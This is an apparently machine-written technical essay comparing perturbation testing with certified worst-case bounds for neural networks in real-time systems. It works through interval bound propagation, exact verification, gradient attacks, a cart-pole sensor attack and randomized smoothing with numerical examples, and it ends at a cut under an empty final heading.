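# Worst-case bounds instead of perturbation testing for neural networks that decide in real time

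## The question a real-time system must answer about its input

Robustness verification of neural networks is the study of how much a network's output can change when its input is slightly wrong. It matters most for networks that steer machines or manage live traffic, because their input is never exact. A radar reports another vehicle's position with some error. Glare, dirt or deliberate tampering alters the pixels of a camera image. The network must still make a decision, and in a real-time system it may have only milliseconds to do so. *RRISE* (2026), a paper on faster robustness guarantees, lists robotics and speech recognition as fields that combine tight time limits with disturbed inputs.

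Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, defines a feed-forward neural network as a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector and applies a fixed function, the activation, to the result. Much of the verification literature deals with one activation, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A forward pass, which is one evaluation of the network on one input, can be very quick. Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured 0.30 milliseconds on a desktop processor for a small network that steers a simulated robot around pedestrians.

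That forward pass gives the output for the observed input, but the system needs to know about the true input, which it does not have. It may know that each reading lies within some distance $\varepsilon$ of the true value. The possible true inputs then fill a box centred on the observation, with half-width $\varepsilon$ along every axis. This box is an example of a perturbation set, which contains every input that could be the true one, given the observed input and a stated limit on noise or tampering.

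Everett and colleagues allow a separate half-width $\varepsilon$ for each input, since a position in metres and a speed in metres per second have no common scale, and they set it to zero for any input known exactly. Every later guarantee depends on how these half-widths are chosen. Gaussian noise, a common model of sensor error, is unbounded, so no finite box is certain to contain the true input. For that case Everett and colleagues suggest a half-width of two standard deviations, which covers the true value with about 95% confidence.

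With the set fixed, the question becomes precise: what is the worst output the network can give anywhere in it? Suppose that low outputs are the dangerous ones, as when the output is a score for how well an action will turn out. Perturbation testing draws a finite number of altered copies of the input from the set, runs a forward pass on each and records the lowest output. The alternative is to calculate a certified bound, a number that provably lies at or below every output the network can give on the set. The true worst case sits between the two results:

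$$\text{certified bound}\;\le\;\text{true worst case}\;\le\;\text{lowest output found by testing}$$

The right-hand inequality holds because every tested copy belongs to the set, and the lowest of some outputs cannot undercut the lowest of all of them. The left-hand one holds only if the method is sound, meaning that it never certifies a property that is false. Soundness is a one-sided demand. As the survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) explains, a method that overestimates the range of possible outputs can fail to prove a property that does in fact hold. (Where high outputs are the danger, both inequalities turn round.)

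Testing can therefore refute safety with a single copy that breaks the safety requirement, since the true input might be exactly that copy. But even a million copies that meet the requirement don't prove safety, which a bound can do. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (2026), which deals with learned controllers for internet traffic, notes that testing gives the operator no limit on how far the worst observed case is from the true worst case. Random copies are particularly weak evidence against an attacker because, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*, damaging perturbations take little computation to find but seldom turn up by chance unless they are large.

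A directed search for bad inputs works better than testing random copies, but it can also miss inputs that cause errors. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a standard attack, with 200 steps and 10 random restarts, failed to make a small network misclassify an image of a handwritten eight. An exhaustive search of the same set of perturbations found a version that the network classified as a two.

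### A network small enough to work by hand

Two inputs, two ReLU units and one output are enough to show all of this:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad y=h_1-h_2$$

The sensors read $(1,\,0.5)$, and each reading may be off by up to $\varepsilon=0.1$. Safety requires $y$ to stay above 0.7. A forward pass on these readings gives $h_1=1.5$, $h_2=0.5$ and $y=1$.

We first test three copies from the box, $(0.95,\,0.45)$, $(1.08,\,0.52)$ and $(1.02,\,0.57)$, and get outputs of 0.90, 1.04 and 1.14. All three outputs are above 0.7, which is encouraging but proves nothing about the rest of the box.

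For the certified bound, the simplest tool is interval bound propagation, which passes a range through the network where a forward pass would pass a number. Gowal and colleagues describe each range by its midpoint $\mu$ and half-width $r$. A layer with weights $W$ and constants $b$ turns these into

$$\mu' = W\mu+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r$$

where $|W|$ is the matrix $W$ with its minus signs removed. ReLU never falls as its argument rises, so it is enough to apply it to the two ends of each range. The whole calculation costs about as much as two forward passes.

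In the example, $x_1$ lies in $[0.9,\,1.1]$ and $x_2$ in $[0.4,\,0.6]$. The sum $x_1+x_2$ has midpoint 1.5 and half-width 0.2, and the difference $x_1-x_2$ has midpoint 0.5 and the same half-width. Both ranges are positive, so ReLU changes neither, and $h_1$ lies in $[1.3,\,1.7]$ and $h_2$ in $[0.3,\,0.7]$. The lower bound on $y$ is the smallest $h_1$ minus the largest $h_2$, or $1.3-0.7=0.6$. The upper bound is $1.7-0.3=1.4$. Interval bound propagation therefore certifies that $y$ lies in $[0.6,\,1.4]$.

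The true range is narrower. Because $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$ stay positive everywhere in the box, both units remain active, and the network reduces to

$$y=(x_1+x_2)-(x_1-x_2)=2x_2$$

which runs from 0.8 to 1.2. So the system is safe with 0.1 to spare, and neither method has shown it. Three samples cannot prove the requirement, and the interval bound of 0.6 is too loose to.

The bound is loose because interval arithmetic treats $h_1$ and $h_2$ as independent and so allows a combination of values that no single input can produce. The unit $h_1$ can equal 1.3 only when $x_1$ is 0.9, while $h_2$ can equal 0.7 only when $x_1$ is 1.1.

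Moving the safety threshold, with everything else left as it is, brings out the position of somebody who has only the two results and not the algebra:

| Safety requires | In truth | Three tested copies (lowest 0.90) | Interval bound (0.60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y>0.5$ | safe | no violation found | proves safety |
| $y>0.7$ | safe | no violation found | undecided |
| $y>0.85$ | unsafe | no violation found | undecided |
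| $y>0.95$ | unsafe | violation found | undecided |

The evidence is the same in the second and third rows, but the truth is opposite. Running the system based on the tests is right in one case and wrong in the other, while requiring a proof means stopping it in both.

More computation can separate them. Cut the range of $x_1$ into four equal slices and propagate each slice on its own: the lower bound rises to 0.75 in every one, and since the slices together cover the box, that proves $y>0.7$. Cutting $x_2$ into four would have been wasted effort, because the slice nearest 0.4 keeps the old bound of 0.6. (Another remedy is linear relaxation, which carries formulas in the inputs through the network along with the ranges; here $x_1$ would cancel and the bound would come out at exactly 0.8.)

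Conservatism is the gap between a certified bound and the true worst case, and also the overcautious behaviour that results. In the small example the gap is 0.2. In the pedestrian simulation, one action with a large perturbation set had a lowest sampled score of 0.3 and a certified bound of 0.16, according to Everett and colleagues. A robot that chooses by such bounds avoids some safe actions. *Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Efficient Partitioning* (Everett, Habibi and How, 2020) measures this effect. It presents algorithms that tighten the bounds by choosing where to divide the perturbation set, and tests them on a robot that knew another agent's position only to within half a metre. With the undivided set, the robot took 9 seconds to reach its goal. With the tighter bounds, it took 7 seconds and still avoided the other agent.

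### Why fast methods accept loose bounds

We could find the true worst case above with one line of algebra because both units stayed active across the whole box. In a larger network, many units will be active for some inputs in the perturbation set and inactive for others. If we fix one on-off pattern for all the units, the network becomes a linear formula again, and a standard linear program can quickly find its minimum over the part of the box where that pattern holds. But a network with $n$ units can have up to $2^n$ patterns. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studied prototype collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft with 300 ReLUs each, which allows up to $2^{300}$ patterns, a 91-digit number.

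A good search need not visit every combination of on and off units. The Reluplex algorithm puts off deciding whether a unit is on or off until it has to, and many units turn out never to matter. But nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and there is a mathematical reason to doubt that one exists. Computing exact worst cases for ReLU networks is NP-complete when stated as a yes-or-no question: does some input that meets given linear conditions produce an output that meets given linear conditions? A network can encode a logical formula so that finding such an input amounts to satisfying the formula. A method that was always fast for networks would therefore also be fast for a huge family of search problems for which no such method is known.

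Katz and colleagues published this result in 2017. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, repaired flaws in the proof and found that the difficulty persists even in networks with a single layer and a single output. They also found that if the number of ReLUs is capped at a fixed limit, the running time grows only polynomially with the rest of the problem. This helps little in practice, because networks worth deploying tend to have many ReLUs.

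NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and many cases are easy, but a system with a deadline cannot count on getting an easy one. Brau and colleagues conclude that exact verification cannot be used in real time on any network of interesting size, even where an occasional missed deadline would be tolerable. Interval bound propagation takes the same amount of work as two passes through the network, whatever the input. For a designer who must guarantee an answer in time, this predictability may matter as much as the speed, although the method gives a loose bound.

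### Before deployment, or at the moment of decision

Exact methods are most useful when there is no deadline. An engineer can take a finished network and try to prove, once and before deployment, that a property holds over a whole region of its input domain. Katz and colleagues did this for the aircraft networks. They proved, for example, that a network always advises "clear of conflict" when the intruding aircraft is far enough away. A proof that a stated property holds for every input in a stated set is called a certificate.

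The rules of an annual competition for verification tools would allow 3.6 minutes per problem for a benchmark of 100 problems, or an hour per problem for a benchmark of six, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). These are upper limits, and tools often finish sooner. Still, 3.6 minutes is long enough for 720,000 forward passes of the pedestrian network. The competition still aims to measure both speed and the size of network a tool can handle, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

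The winning tool of 2025, alpha-beta-CROWN, combines counterexample search with certified bounds when there is time for both. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) describe the usual sequence in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*. The tool first searches for a counterexample and stops if it finds one. If the search fails, it calculates a quick certified bound over the whole region. If that bound is too loose, it splits the region into pieces, tens of thousands if necessary, and bounds them in parallel on a graphics processor. The result is "verified", "falsified" or, if time runs out first, "unknown".

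A check at decision time concerns local robustness, which is how far the output can change when one observed input shifts within its perturbation set. Global robustness covers every input in the domain at once and belongs to the work before deployment. The small perturbation set keeps the bounds tighter, but the whole calculation has to fit inside the deadline every time. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes the standard routine for classifiers. The system applies the certificate to the input as it arrives, disturbed or not, then uses the prediction if the certificate succeeds and abstains if it fails. It doesn't need to know the clean input, because the set around the observation already contains it.

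Passing that check means the prediction is stable, not necessarily correct. Brau and colleagues note that if the network is confidently wrong about an input, a certificate guarantees only that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. Abstaining is also difficult outside image classification, since a vehicle in traffic cannot abstain for the next tenth of a second. Its designers need either a simpler trusted controller that takes over when no certificate can be given, or a way to use the bounds themselves to choose among the available actions.

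## Testing perturbed copies: what sampling finds, misses and costs

Perturbation testing needs far less information about a network than a certified bound does. The tester only has to run the network on altered inputs and look at the outputs, without knowing the weights or activations. Testing is therefore the natural first thing to try, and it may be the only option for very large networks. How much it proves depends on whether we want to know how often the network fails or whether it can fail at all.

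### What a clean run establishes

If a copy drawn at random from the perturbation set breaks the safety requirement with probability $p$, then $n$ independently drawn copies all pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. *ProCerDCL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 1% failure rate, at which 100 copies show no failure about 37% of the time.

To get a limit on $p$ from a clean run, find the failure rate at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

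$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If $n$ perturbed copies produce no failures, the tester can state with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below about $3/n$, where the 3 is $-\ln 0.05\approx 2.996$, rounded. Medical researchers use the same rule to bound the risk of side effects that nobody in a trial has suffered. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for trials of more than 30 people, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* uses the exact expression instead of the approximation for smaller ones.

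The formula doesn't depend on the number of inputs or the size of the network, so a thousand perturbed copies with no failures give the same guarantee for a network with a billion weights as for one with ten.

But the limit on $p$ holds only for the distribution that produced the copies. If the tester draws them evenly from the box but the real sensor errors cluster near its edges, the limit does not apply to those errors. Failures also remain possible when $p$ is small. A million copies drawn evenly will almost certainly miss a failing region that fills a billionth of the box. The medical guide has the same warning, that seeing no adverse events does not show that a treatment causes none.

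If 2,000 perturbed copies produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is still 0.15%. A controller that makes 50 decisions a second and fails at that rate would fail every 13 seconds on average.

The usual confidence limits assume that the tester fixed $n$ in advance. If a monitor instead samples until it has seen enough, its repeated looks at the data raise the chance of a wrong verdict. ProCerDCL, which checks whether a compiled network still gives the same predictions as the original, corrects for this and allows a third verdict, "inconclusive". With a permitted disagreement rate of 0.1%, Li and colleagues report 817 acceptances, 4 rejections and 19 inconclusive results in 840 checks. By the simple rule, a limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000 clean copies.

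### Why random noise misses the worst case

A score that just adds up its inputs is enough to separate the two questions. Let it have 10,000 inputs, as many as a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels has, each with weight 1, and let every input be off by up to $\varepsilon$. An error drawn evenly from $[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]$ has variance $\varepsilon^2/3$, and the variances of independent errors add up. Hence

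$$\text{standard deviation of the score}=\sqrt{10{,}000\cdot\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}}\approx 58\,\varepsilon,\qquad \text{worst change}=10{,}000\,\varepsilon$$

The worst change is about 173 times the standard deviation, because random errors mostly cancel, whereas an attacker can change every input so that all the effects move the score in the same direction. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows that with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the worst perturbation moves the score by $\varepsilon m n$. This grows in proportion to $n$, while the effect of independent noise grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$.

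If the score is now $500\,\varepsilon$ above the danger line, an attacker can cross the line by lowering each input by $0.05\,\varepsilon$, a twentieth of the allowance. Random noise would have to land 8.7 standard deviations below its mean to do the same, which happens about twice in $10^{18}$ draws. The worst of a million random copies would typically lower the score by about $280\,\varepsilon$, leaving it well above the line. The tester would correctly report a failure probability below three in a million, but the system would have no protection against tampering. Interval bound propagation finds the full worst-case drop of $10{,}000\,\varepsilon$ in one short calculation, and its bound is exact for a single layer with one output.

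Trained classifiers show a similar gap. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that, for linear classifiers with $d$ inputs, random noise has to be larger than the smallest harmful perturbation by a factor of order $\sqrt d$ to have the same effect. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) considers an attacker who can choose any perturbation within a random subspace of $m$ dimensions. The factor is then about $\sqrt{d/m}$, so an attacker restricted to 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only about ten times the minimum.

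Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, turn this into a probability of detection. Let the boundary between two classes be flat and pass at distance $\varepsilon$ from the input, and draw copies evenly from a ball of radius $\delta$ around it. The chance that a copy lands across the boundary is at most

$$\frac12\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{n/2}$$

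with $n$ now the number of inputs. For noise of up to twice the boundary's distance, a network with two inputs would fail on about one copy in five, and testing would expose it at once. With 3,072 inputs, the size of a small colour photograph, the chance is below one in $10^{190}$.

The experiments in the same paper start from images that a gradient-based attack had already pushed into the wrong class, so a failing input existed for each one. The researchers drew 2,000 random perturbations per image, up to some multiple of the size of the successful attack, and counted the image as exposed if any of them changed the prediction.

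| Test images | Inputs per image | Attack succeeds | Exposed by noise up to 2× | up to 5× | up to 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 784 | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs | 2,700 | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 3,072 | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| ImageNet (large photographs, ResNet50 network) | 150,528 | 94.2% | not measured | not measured | 2.5% |

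The exposure figures are shares of the images on which the attack succeeded, and the first three rows are medians over a series of two-class problems. With noise up to twice the size of the attack, testing 2,000 copies missed the fault in more than 99% of the inputs known to have one.

The flat-boundary formula, however, underestimates how often sampling finds failures. For the small photographs, with noise ten times the attack size, it predicts about one hit in ten million copies. At that rate, 2,000 copies should have exposed almost no images, but they exposed 40.6%. Real boundaries evidently curve, and the attack may not have found the nearest failing input. The formula correctly predicts that noise of a given relative size finds far fewer failures in the largest images, but it gets the actual rates wrong.

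Whether any of this matters depends on where the perturbations come from. If the only threat is sensor noise, and the tester has its distribution right, an input that noise almost never produces is a small risk. Against an attacker, the rarity of such inputs is no defence. (Randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies, does get a worst-case guarantee from samples, but the guarantee covers the vote and not the original network.)

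### Searching with the gradient

A tester who can see inside the network has a better tool than noise. The gradient gives, for each input, how fast the output changes as that input rises, and a single backward pass through the network computes all these slopes together. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues moves every input by the full $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction increases the error:

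$$\eta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x J\right)$$

Here $J$ is the cost that training tried to minimize. If $J$ rises as the score with 10,000 inputs falls, the method finds the worst perturbation for that score in one step. It does the same for any linear classifier with two classes. One such classifier, trained to tell handwritten threes from sevens, had an error rate of 1.6%. The method raised this to 99% by shifting each pixel by a quarter of its range.

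The gradient method is only approximate on networks with several layers, but it is still effective. A network with an error rate of about 1% on ordinary handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered ones. Goodfellow and colleagues also trained networks on digits with two kinds of random noise of the same maximum size. Those networks still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of the altered digits, because the random copies had included almost none of the perturbations that cause errors. Training on inputs found with the gradient cut the rate to 17.9%.

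Why, then, does a failed search prove nothing? The gradient describes the network at one point, and the slopes change wherever a ReLU switches on or off. One unit is enough to show it. Let

$$y=1-20\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.05)$$

with a reading of $x=0$, a possible error of 0.1 and a requirement that $y$ stay above 0.5. At the reading the unit is off and the slope is zero, so a search that starts there has no direction to follow. It stays put and reports $y=1$. But at $x=0.1$ the output is 0. Random copies would do better in this case, because one in eight falls in the failing region. The interval bound gives $y\ge 0$, which is exact.

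Practical attacks take many small steps and restart from random points, which would solve this toy problem quickly. In larger networks, these measures only improve the odds of success. The attack on the handwritten eight, for example, failed despite 200 steps and 10 restarts. A controller that rounds its output to a few fixed levels is even harder to attack this way because its slope is zero almost everywhere.

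### A balancing controller with a faulty angle sensor

The perturbations discussed so far each affect one decision, but a controller acts repeatedly, and its errors can build up. Wang, Weng and Daniel (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*, studied this on the cart-pole, a standard exercise in which a cart moves back and forth to keep a pole upright. Their controller was a small ReLU network with 16 units in each hidden layer. The measurement of the pole's angle could be wrong by a bounded amount at every time step, indefinitely.

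They measured both the measurement error and the tilt it caused in units of 0.014 degrees. They simulated one million time steps with random errors of up to 5 units. At 0.02 seconds a step, that is more than five hours of balancing. The tilt had a standard deviation of 1.1 units and never exceeded 5.2 units. Someone who saw only these results might conclude that a tilt above 5.2 units is a one-in-a-million event.

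A designed sequence of errors, no larger than the random ones, tilted the pole by 31.4 units (nearly 29 standard deviations) in 2,500 steps, or 50 seconds.

Wang and colleagues built the attack without gradient search. They used a linear approximation of the cart, pole and controller together to calculate how an error at each earlier step would affect the final tilt. They then set each error to its full size, with whichever sign added to the tilt. The effects add up as in the sum of 10,000 inputs, with 2,500 time steps in place of the pixels. Physically, these errors push the system at its resonant frequency, as someone pushes a swing, and random errors rarely keep that rhythm for long.

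The damage is slight, since 31.4 units is less than half a degree and the pole doesn't fall. But the estimate of the largest tilt from the simulation was only a sixth of the tilt the attack caused, even though the machine is very simple and only one measurement was disturbed.

The attack doesn't establish the worst case either, because it ignores any behaviour of the controller that the linear approximation leaves out. To get an upper bound, Wang and colleagues used bound propagation to enclose the network's possible outputs over a range of readings. They then showed that the cart and pole can never leave that range when driven by any output in the enclosure. This certifies a tilt of at most 50 for errors slightly larger than 5 units, so the true worst case at 5 units is between 31.4 and 50. These results can't determine whether the tilt would stay within a safety limit of 40.

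### Language models, where sampling has its best case

A cart-pole controller is small enough to bound, but exact verification takes far too long for large language models. It also needs the model's weights, which companies that sell access often keep private. Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2026), in *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation*, propose sampling as a substitute that could monitor such a model in operation. Their method, RoMA, needs only the model's outputs and estimates how often a perturbation leads to a wrong answer. For a service that regularly handles typing errors and rewordings, this frequency may be more useful than knowing that some damaging input exists, since a large model almost certainly has one.

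RoMA perturbs an input many times and records the model's confidence in the correct answer each time. It then checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, first applying a standard transformation to remove skew if necessary. If they do, the fitted curve gives the share of perturbations that would push the confidence below a threshold, even when no sampled copy fell that low.

The estimated failure rate depends heavily on the normality assumption. Suppose 500 copies have an average confidence of 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.075. A threshold of 0.50 is four standard deviations below the average, so under a normal distribution about 3 copies in 100,000 would fall below it. Without the assumption, if none of the 500 copies falls below the threshold, the tester can only put an upper limit of $3/500$, or 0.6%, on the failure rate, which is nearly 200 times as high. The difference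 comes entirely from the assumed shape of the distribution's far tail, where the tester has no data.

Levy and colleagues tested the assumption on two versions of BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, trained to label film reviews as positive or negative. They perturbed the numerical representations of 1,821 sentences. The scores passed the normality check for 82% of the sentences with the first version and 75% with the second, so the method lacked its statistical basis for the rest. An estimated 97.2% of perturbed inputs kept the right label with the first version and 96.6% with the second.

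With typing errors the assumption broke down. The researchers took 500 sentences and made 500 misspelled copies of each, and the scores did not follow a normal distribution even after the transformation. The estimates came out at 94.4% and 93.9% all the same, and here it was possible to check them, because a sentence has only so many single-letter errors. Trying every one across all 1,821 sentences gave 94.6% and 93.8%. That is good agreement for an average over a whole collection, though it doesn't show that the estimate for any single sentence is right. (The exhaustive count is also a reminder that testing becomes proof when the perturbation set is small enough to try in full, as in one experiment with the video game Pong.)

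The comparison with formal verification used much smaller networks. The reference method, Exact Count, calculates the exact share of inputs that violate a property. RoMA's estimates were within one percentage point of that share on the six synthetic networks where Exact Count finished. RoMA took seven to nine minutes on each of these networks. Exact Count took from 3.5 minutes to just over an hour, and was faster than RoMA on two of the smallest. Exact Count had not finished after 24 hours on one larger synthetic network and five of the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, while RoMA took at most about 15 minutes on them.

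Sampling was faster than Exact Count in these timings, but Exact Count has to measure the failing region, which is harder than ruling one out, as a certified bound does. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how sampling would fare against interval bound propagation. For one network, the true violation rate was 10.6% and RoMA's estimate was 9.6%. That is close enough for most purposes, but an estimate with an error of one percentage point would be useless for deciding whether a failure rate is below one in a thousand.

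Evaluating all 1,821 sentences took up to 36 minutes on a workstation graphics card, or a little over a second per sentence. The typing-error evaluations took more than ten hours. A second per input might be acceptable for a service that screens documents, but it is too slow for a vehicle. BERT is also much smaller than the language models now in use.

### What the copies cost

If the copies run one after another, the time is simply

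$$\text{time}=\text{number of copies}\times\text{time per forward pass}$$

The small pedestrian-avoidance network, at 0.30 milliseconds per pass on a desktop processor, makes a favourable example:

| Clean copies | Failure probability below (95% confidence) | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | 8.7% | 10 ms |
| 100 | 3.0% | 30 ms |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.9 s |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 5 min |

Halving the limit doubles the time. Interval bound propagation would take about 0.6 milliseconds, though its bound might be too loose to decide anything.

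The copies don't depend on one another, so a graphics processor (GPU) can run them in parallel as a batch. For a small network, a hundred copies may take hardly longer than one. The GPU also reads the weights from memory once for the whole batch instead of once per copy. When the batch exceeds what the GPU can run at once, the time again starts to rise in proportion to the number of copies.

Batching speeds up a gradient search much less. Each step starts from the result of the previous one, so 200 steps must run one after another on any hardware, and only the restarts can run in parallel.

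Batching does not reduce the arithmetic either. At every decision, a hundred copies still need a hundred times as many multiplications as one, and most of the extra energy those multiplications would use. The copies also need memory: 2,000 copies of a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, at four bytes per value, fill 1.2 gigabytes before the network starts calculating. A desktop machine can supply this. A drone or a small robot runs on a battery, and its processor may have no GPU, or one that is already busy processing camera images. On such hardware the copies have to wait their turn again, and the deadline limits how many the tester can run.

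## Randomized smoothing: a guarantee bought with thousands of copies

Randomized smoothing can provide a worst-case guarantee using perturbed copies because it changes what the system outputs. The system runs many noisy copies of the input and returns the class that most of them receive. Random copies tend to miss very small failing regions, which an attacker may still find. But a region that almost no copy hits contributes almost no votes, so it hardly matters whether the copies find it.

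Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier $f$ and define the smoothed classifier $g$ by

$$g(x)=\text{the class } c \text{ that maximizes } P\big(f(x+z)=c\big),\qquad z\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

The noise $z$ is Gaussian and independent for each input, with a standard deviation $\sigma$ that the designer chooses. Let $p_A$ be the probability that a noisy copy receives the winning class $A$. If $p_A$ is above one half, $g$ returns $A$ for every input closer to $x$ than

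$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)=1.28$, because 90% of a normal distribution lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its mean. If 90% of copies receive $A$ and $\sigma=0.5$, the radius is 0.64.

The radius is a straight-line distance, so the perturbation set is a ball instead of a box. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of length 1 could change one pixel by its full range of 255 brightness steps, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each. A ball of radius $R$ contains a box of half-width $R/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a ball of radius 0.5 contains a box with a half-width of only a third of a brightness step. The two shapes differ much less for a controller with a few inputs.

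### Why a small shift cannot overturn a large majority

Suppose an attacker moves the input from $x$ to $x+\delta$. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it, but if $\delta$ is small compared with $\sigma$, the old and new clouds largely overlap, so most of the votes come from points that both cover. The proof bounds how many votes $A$ could lose.

It does so by finding the worst classifier, the one that gives $A$ the fewest votes around $x+\delta$ among all those that give $A$ at least a share $p_A$ of the votes around $x$. This classifier should assign the rival class $B$ to points that are much more common in the cloud around $x+\delta$ than in the cloud around $x$, because $A$ then loses the most votes around $x+\delta$ for each vote it loses around $x$. How much more common a point is in the new cloud depends only on how far it lies in the direction of $\delta$. So the worst classifier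 has a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$, with $B$ on the far side.

For $A$ to have its share $p_A$ before the move, this boundary must lie at a distance $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from $x$. The move brings the centre of the cloud closer to the boundary by $\|\delta\|$, the length of $\delta$, and leaves $A$ with a share of

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right)$$

This stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|<\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, which is the stated radius. A real network has more complicated boundaries, but it can't lose more votes than the worst case. Because a classifier could have the flat boundary, nobody can prove a larger radius from $p_A$ alone.

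We can check the formula on the one-unit network where the gradient search failed. Its output was $y=1-20\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.05)$, the reading was 0, and $y$ had to stay above 0.5, which holds for $x$ below 0.075. With noise of $\sigma=0.1$, a copy is safe with probability $\Phi(0.75)=0.773$. The formula gives a radius of $0.1\times0.75=0.075$, exactly the distance to the failing region.

The argument uses only the share of votes, so it applies to a network of any size or design, including one whose weights are secret. In 2019 this made smoothing the only certified method that anyone had shown to work on ImageNet, a standard collection of large photographs in 1,000 classes.

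### What more copies buy

Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the system estimates it from votes. Cohen and colleagues first run the network on 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the winning class. They then run it on a fresh batch, typically of 100,000, and count the votes for that class. From the count they calculate a lower confidence bound, the value of $p_A$ at which the chance of getting at least that many votes would be $\alpha=0.001$. If the bound is above one half, it replaces $p_A$ in the formula; otherwise the system abstains.

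If the network classifies 900 of 1,000 copies as $A$, the lower bound on $p_A$ is about 0.87 and the certified radius is about $1.1\sigma$, compared with $1.28\sigma$ if $p_A$ were known to be 0.9.

At best, all $n$ copies agree. The lower bound is then $\alpha^{1/n}$, by the same reasoning as the $3/n$ rule, and the radius is $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\alpha^{1/n})$. The times below assume 1.1 milliseconds per copy, the rate Cohen and colleagues achieved on ImageNet.

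| Copies, all agreeing | $p_A$ is at least | Certified radius | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | $1.50\,\sigma$ | 0.11 s |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | $2.46\,\sigma$ | 1.1 s |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | $3.20\,\sigma$ | 11 s |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | $3.81\,\sigma$ | 110 s |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | $4.35\,\sigma$ | 18 min |

Going from 100 copies to 100,000 multiplies the computation by 1,000 but the certified radius by only 2.5. This limit comes entirely from estimating a probability with a finite number of samples, so even a network that returned $A$ for every input, whose true radius is infinite, would get a certified radius no larger than these figures.

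The 110 seconds per image was measured in 2019 on one RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. At that rate, certifying the 50,000 images in a standard ImageNet test set would take more than 1,500 hours, according to *RRISE*. Even the small pedestrian-avoidance network would need 30 seconds to process 100,000 copies one after another, while interval bound propagation takes under a millisecond.

Raising the confidence takes far fewer extra copies than raising the radius. An $\alpha$ of 0.001 allows a system that makes 50 decisions a second one false certificate every 20 seconds on average. Lowering $\alpha$ to one in a billion lengthens that interval to about 230 days and, with 100,000 agreeing copies, reduces the radius only from $3.81\sigma$ to $3.53\sigma$.

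A designer can also enlarge the radius by raising $\sigma$, but the extra noise hides more of the image. With $\sigma=0.25$, the smoothed ImageNet classifier of Cohen and colleagues was right on 67% of images, and both right and certified to a radius of 0.5 on 49%. With $\sigma=1$, it was right on 44%, and both right and certified to a radius of 3 on 12%. The researchers trained both classifiers on images with added noise. The theorem doesn't require this, but a network trained only on clean images tends to spread its votes across classes when the images are noisy.

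Many systems could use fewer copies. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, argue that a hundredth or a thousandth of the usual number is enough, with little loss. The loss depends on the input. When 90% of copies agree, cutting the number from 100,000 to 1,000 reduces the certified radius only from about $1.26\sigma$ to about $1.11\sigma$. When all copies agree, the same cut reduces it by a third, which is acceptable if the system needs only a modest radius. But a vehicle rarely has time to run a large network 1,000 times between decisions.

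### The guarantee covers the vote, not the network

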